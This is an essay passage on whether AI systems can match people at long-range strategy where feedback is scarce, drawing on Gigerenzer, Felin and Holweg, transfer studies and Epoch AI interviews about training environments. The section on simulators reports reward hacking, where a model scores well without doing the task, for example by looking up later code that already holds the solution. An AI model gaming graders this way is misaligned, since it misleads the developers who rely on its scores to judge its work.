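According to the parity reply, the lack of feedback on long-range strategy handicaps people and machines equally. Some researchers disagree, arguing that people cope much better than machines when data are scarce or out of date, and can act well even when the data are misleading. If they are right, people have an advantage in the tasks that lack a checker.

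### Simple rules in an unstable world

In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2023) draws on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a "small world", such as a lottery, the decision-maker knows everything that could happen and its consequences. In a "large world", the list of possibilities is incomplete or changes unexpectedly, so nobody can give them meaningful probabilities. Gigerenzer reserves the word "uncertainty" for large worlds. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. People handle it with heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information.

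His main example is Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers compared 50 million search queries with past flu figures and combined 45 of the best matches. The program learnt from data for 2003 to 2007 that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the program's estimates were too low for months. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160, and the program then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. An article on disease surveillance, *Social media*, attributes the overestimates partly to news coverage, which led people to search for flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

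Gigerenzer compares Google's program with a rule that uses a single number, the most recent week's share of flu visits, as its prediction for this week. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 9 percent, compared with 20 percent for the program.

A small calculation shows when ignoring the past helps. Suppose a quantity either varies randomly around a fixed level or drifts, with each week's random change added to the previous week's value. In both cases the random part has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the typical error of two ways of predicting next week's value.

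| | Repeat last week's value | Average the last ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Drifting level | 1.00 | 1.96 |

Old data improve the forecast in the stable world and nearly double the error in the drifting one.

This is a good argument against needless complexity, but a weak one for human superiority. Both competitors were algorithms, and the engineers who kept adding variables were people. The rule also depends on new figures from doctors every week, so it works where feedback is frequent. Its advantage fades as the forecast reaches further ahead, and strategists have to look ahead for years. In another test that Gigerenzer describes, none of four more complex models beat the rule one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four weeks.

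Gigerenzer also imagines a parent choosing between letting a child swim in a river and letting it climb trees. The records show one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child. One more case barely changes the tally, yet any sensible parent would now avoid the river, because they know things about crocodiles that the tally leaves out. An algorithm given only the tally will get this wrong, but a language model's training text also covers crocodiles. Similarly, the forecasting systems that had matched the best human forecasters by the summer of 2026 were predicting politics, which is far from stable, and they had current news to work from.

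### Theories that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that language models learn which words tend to occur together in existing text, and so reproduce whatever people have said most often. They reject the view that beliefs should always be as strong as the evidence for them. In their account, people often arrive at new knowledge by starting with a belief that goes beyond the evidence or against it, which they call a "data-belief asymmetry". The belief motivates someone to work out a causal theory, which suggests experiments that produce evidence that did not exist before.

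Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that human flight was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and the American scientist Samuel Langley failed in front of large audiences in 1903. Nine weeks later, the Wright brothers succeeded. They had studied why earlier attempts failed and had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of wings of different shapes at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high.

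Felin and Holweg admit that they chose this case "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell a delusion from an idea ahead of its time until later. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 inventors each pursue an idea that experts reject, and ten turn out to be right. If people remember only those ten, every famous contrarian was right, even though the experts were right 99 percent of the time. Backing all 1,000 could still pay if one success were worth more than 100 times the cost of an attempt. That gives a society a reason to tolerate contrarians, but a chief executive still has no reason to assume that she is one of the ten.

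Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, so belief alone cannot explain the Wrights' success. The brothers' method probably explains more of it, and it gave them a great deal of feedback. Air behaves the same way from one day to the next, and they could repeat a wind-tunnel test as often as they liked. They had little evidence that powered flight was possible, but the wind tunnel they built was an excellent checker for lift, so their success is not an example of learning without a checker. A company cannot test a ten-year plan this way.

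Felin and several other scholars continued the argument in a 2026 debate, also published as *Can AI Do Strategy?*. Karim Lakhani pointed out that the Wrights built on 30 years of research and failure, and argued that most strategy recombines existing ideas. He also thought critics were comparing AI with a perfect causal reasoner instead of a human expert. In one study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of cavities. Felipe Csaszar replied to Felin that people also learn only from past experience. He expects AI to find new strategies by searching huge numbers of possibilities, or by having one model propose a plan while others criticise it and play competitors and customers.

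Machines can produce ideas that contradict past data when they have a way to test them. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and changed how professionals play, and the adversary that beat KataGo won with moves that any strong player would have rejected. Felin and Holweg's description fits models that only imitate text. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, so training can favor a rare correct answer over a common mistake. This training isn't available where nobody can score the answers, as with most long-range strategy, so Felin and Holweg's objection is stronger there.

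In the 2026 debate, Felin cited new evidence from two studies. In the first, by Bonelli, venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools put more money into companies that resembled past successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ones that produced rare, very large gains. This is a real drawback of learning from past deals, although those tools predicted outcomes and did not propose or test ideas. In the second, by Gius, disagreement among the judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success. Felin concludes that value lies in unusual beliefs, which systems trained on whole populations are poorly equipped to recognise. But a computer can easily measure how much judges disagree, so a formula could also use disagreement to predict success.

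Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. Felin argues that these models just summarise the beliefs of their time. He and Holweg had similarly supposed that a model trained on text up to 1633 would dismiss Galileo. Felin cites no scored test of his claim. To test it fairly, researchers could pick an invention made soon after the cutoff, let the model propose experiments, give it the results, and check whether its designs improved. Engineers limited to the same information would provide a comparison, although they would already know that the invention worked.

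### Other people's feedback

Most people who act without feedback of their own rely on feedback that others received. The Wright brothers, for example, obtained details of earlier flights from the Smithsonian Institution before they built anything. Teaching and writing pass on what others learnt, often through great effort or loss, and a language model can learn from far more of this writing than any person could read.

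Inherited knowledge is reliable only if somebody once had good feedback. An engineering textbook passes on tested results, but a book about the habits of successful firms also passes on habits that accompanied success only by luck. Sometimes experts are wrong, as Kelvin was. Felin and Holweg accept that trusting scientific consensus is rational in most cases, but the exceptions are hard to recognise in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision Making*, Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge the risk that models trained on past data will recommend conventional strategies. Business students who read the same cases run that risk too.

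Text also leaves out some of what experts know. Mari Sako, another participant in the debate, argues that much of a strategist's know-how comes from practice and is hard to write down. Similarly, some of the cues the nurses used to recognise infections in premature babies were missing from the medical literature. A trainee could have picked up those cues by working beside an experienced nurse, but a model trained on every medical journal could not have learned them until interviewers recorded them.

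### Skills carried over from checkable tasks

A learner might also practise on tasks that have a checker and apply the skill to tasks that don't. AI developers would benefit greatly if skills learned in mathematics transferred this way, because mathematical answers are easy to check.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics. The models generally improved on mathematics tests they had not practised, but the skill did not readily carry over to code, science or logic. On a logic puzzle, the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse as their mathematical training continued.

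The training method seems to matter as well as the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models that learnt mathematics by reinforcement learning with models that learnt it by supervised fine-tuning, which means copying worked solutions. On other tasks, such as coding, planning, conversation and following instructions, the models trained by reinforcement learning did much better, while those that had copied solutions often lost earlier abilities. The two results are compatible, because reinforcement learning can transfer better than copying and still transfer little.

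AI companies' spending suggests that they do not rely on transfer from mathematics alone. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well to other abilities. Demand is growing instead for tasks that resemble office work, such as filing reports or updating customer records. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such training environments. If practice in mathematics and code were enough to make a model good at office work, companies would have less reason to pay for these environments, though direct practice might still be quicker.

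Human skills don't transfer far either. Hogarth and colleagues mention the psychologist Edward Thorndike's influential 1903 theory that transfer depends on the "identical elements" two tasks share. By this theory, tennis should help with badminton much more than with chess. Examples from professional work support it. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud, and canvassers who had held thousands of conversations were much less persuasive than AI once they had to type. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites neuroscience research for the more hopeful view that learning mathematics strengthens people's reasoning in general. This is difficult to establish, because people who already reason well are more likely to continue with mathematics.

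The experiments with language models do not directly test transfer to work that has no checker, because the researchers needed some way to score every task. General models did well at persuasion and political forecasting, which are closer to such work. But these models had read an enormous amount about politics, so their success may come more from that reading than from practice in mathematics.

### Dividing a long task into parts

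Barak and Edelman argued that a long task gives a learner very little to learn from if only the final result counts. Suppose an AI system has an even chance of completing each part of a task. On average, it will complete a four-part task once in 16 attempts, but a ten-part task only about once in 1,000. In 64 attempts, it has a 98 percent chance of completing the shorter task at least once, and a 6 percent chance of completing the longer one. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the system learns nothing if all of them fail. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in every 64 or 128 attempts.

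Scoring each part separately avoids the problem. People do this too, as when the Italian and British founders learnt to turn a theory about their customers into hypotheses they could test one at a time.

Checking each part separately may not show whether the whole will work. An aircraft with enough lift, enough thrust and good steering will fly, but a company whose plan passes every partial check can still fail because a rival halves its prices. The problem is milder in software. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same unit tests, although some are better designed than others.

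Someone also has to decide what the parts are. The wind tunnel could test a wing, but it could not have shown that lift, propulsion and steering were the right problems to solve. Sako thinks framing the problem is the part of strategy where people will remain most important. She may be right, but human strategists get little feedback on their framing either. A board that asks how to sell more cameras may never learn that it should have asked about telephones, or may learn it too late to change course.

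### Practice in simulators

Simulators can provide feedback that the real world doesn't. For example, in Hogarth and Emre Soyer's 2011 experiments, people who had watched simulated outcomes answered probability questions accurately and confidently.

For example, in a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 51 percent, which is higher than most people expect. Someone who cannot do the calculation can have a program create 100 random groups of 23. About half of them will contain a shared birthday, and she will soon see that her first guess was too low. The simulation replaces the calculation with counting, which people find much easier. Hogarth and colleagues note that other researchers have used simulated experience to help people make financial decisions and understand climate change.

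The participants' confidence was justified because the simulators were correct. A programmer can simulate the birthday problem correctly because its rules are known. A market simulator reflects only its programmers' assumptions, and if these are wrong, practice will make an executive more confident but no more skilled. Language models might simulate customers more realistically. In the debate on strategy, Jessica Hullman noted that these models have had some success at predicting human behaviour in restricted settings but show signs of systematic bias.

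AI companies already buy simulated workplaces on a large scale. These include copies of websites and office programs, where a model might search for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city or build a table in a spreadsheet. A grader, usually automatic, scores the result. According to Barber and Denain's interviews, a single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as the office messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000.

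These simulators can teach the wrong lesson. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a programming exercise, a model may look up later versions of the code, which already contain the solution. One interviewee said that many copied websites had too many errors to be useful for training. In a simulated market, the equivalent flaw might be a competitor that never responds to a price cut. A system that practised there would learn to start price wars, and so would a business student, unless the student noticed that the competitor's behaviour was odd.

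### Differences that remain

People and machines can use all of these substitutes, but not equally well.

People need far fewer examples than language models do. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, whereas developers trained the leading language models of early 2024 on some 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a child also learns from what it sees and touches, and the models learn many subjects that a five-year-old does not. Even so, the ability to learn from few examples should matter most in strategy, where people have only a few cases to learn from. It helps only when those cases contain a clear lesson. After two failed product launches, an executive may learn something about her customers, or she may form a false belief about why the launches failed.

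People also keep learning while they work. A manager who spends five years in a company learns which suppliers deliver late and which colleagues exaggerate. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release until its developer trains it again. The model can keep notes and read them later, but it has to find the right note at the right time. Learning on the job gives people an advantage in tasks that provide good feedback every day. The advantage is smaller where feedback is poor, as with the psychotherapists whose results declined slightly over the years.

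Machines have an advantage over people because what they learn can be copied. A developer that improves a model can give the new version to every user at once, whereas an experienced executive cannot hand her judgement to a successor. If its customers allowed it, a company whose systems advised 5,000 firms could also combine data on what happened at all of them, including those that later closed, giving it records that no consultant has ever had.

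Copies of a system also make the same mistakes. If 101 managers each have a 60 percent chance of judging a market correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all instead follow the same answer from a system that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will also be right 60 percent of the time. Identical advice would also reduce the variety of strategies that firms try, just as a single bail algorithm would remove the differences between judges. Felin and Holweg add that a firm can hardly gain an advantage from predictions its competitors also have. Csaszar replies that every firm could use the internet in 1995, but only a few saw what to build with it.

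Finally, people are freer to experiment in the world. The Wright brothers could choose their own tests, spend their own money and risk their own lives. An AI system needs someone to give it a budget and permission to act, and its owner may reasonably refuse when a mistake would harm others. This limit comes more from the system's position than from its ability to learn, and its owner could relax it. A system that managed a thousand online shops could try different prices in each and have useful results within days. But if it merged two large companies, it would get one result, years later, as a human chief executive would.
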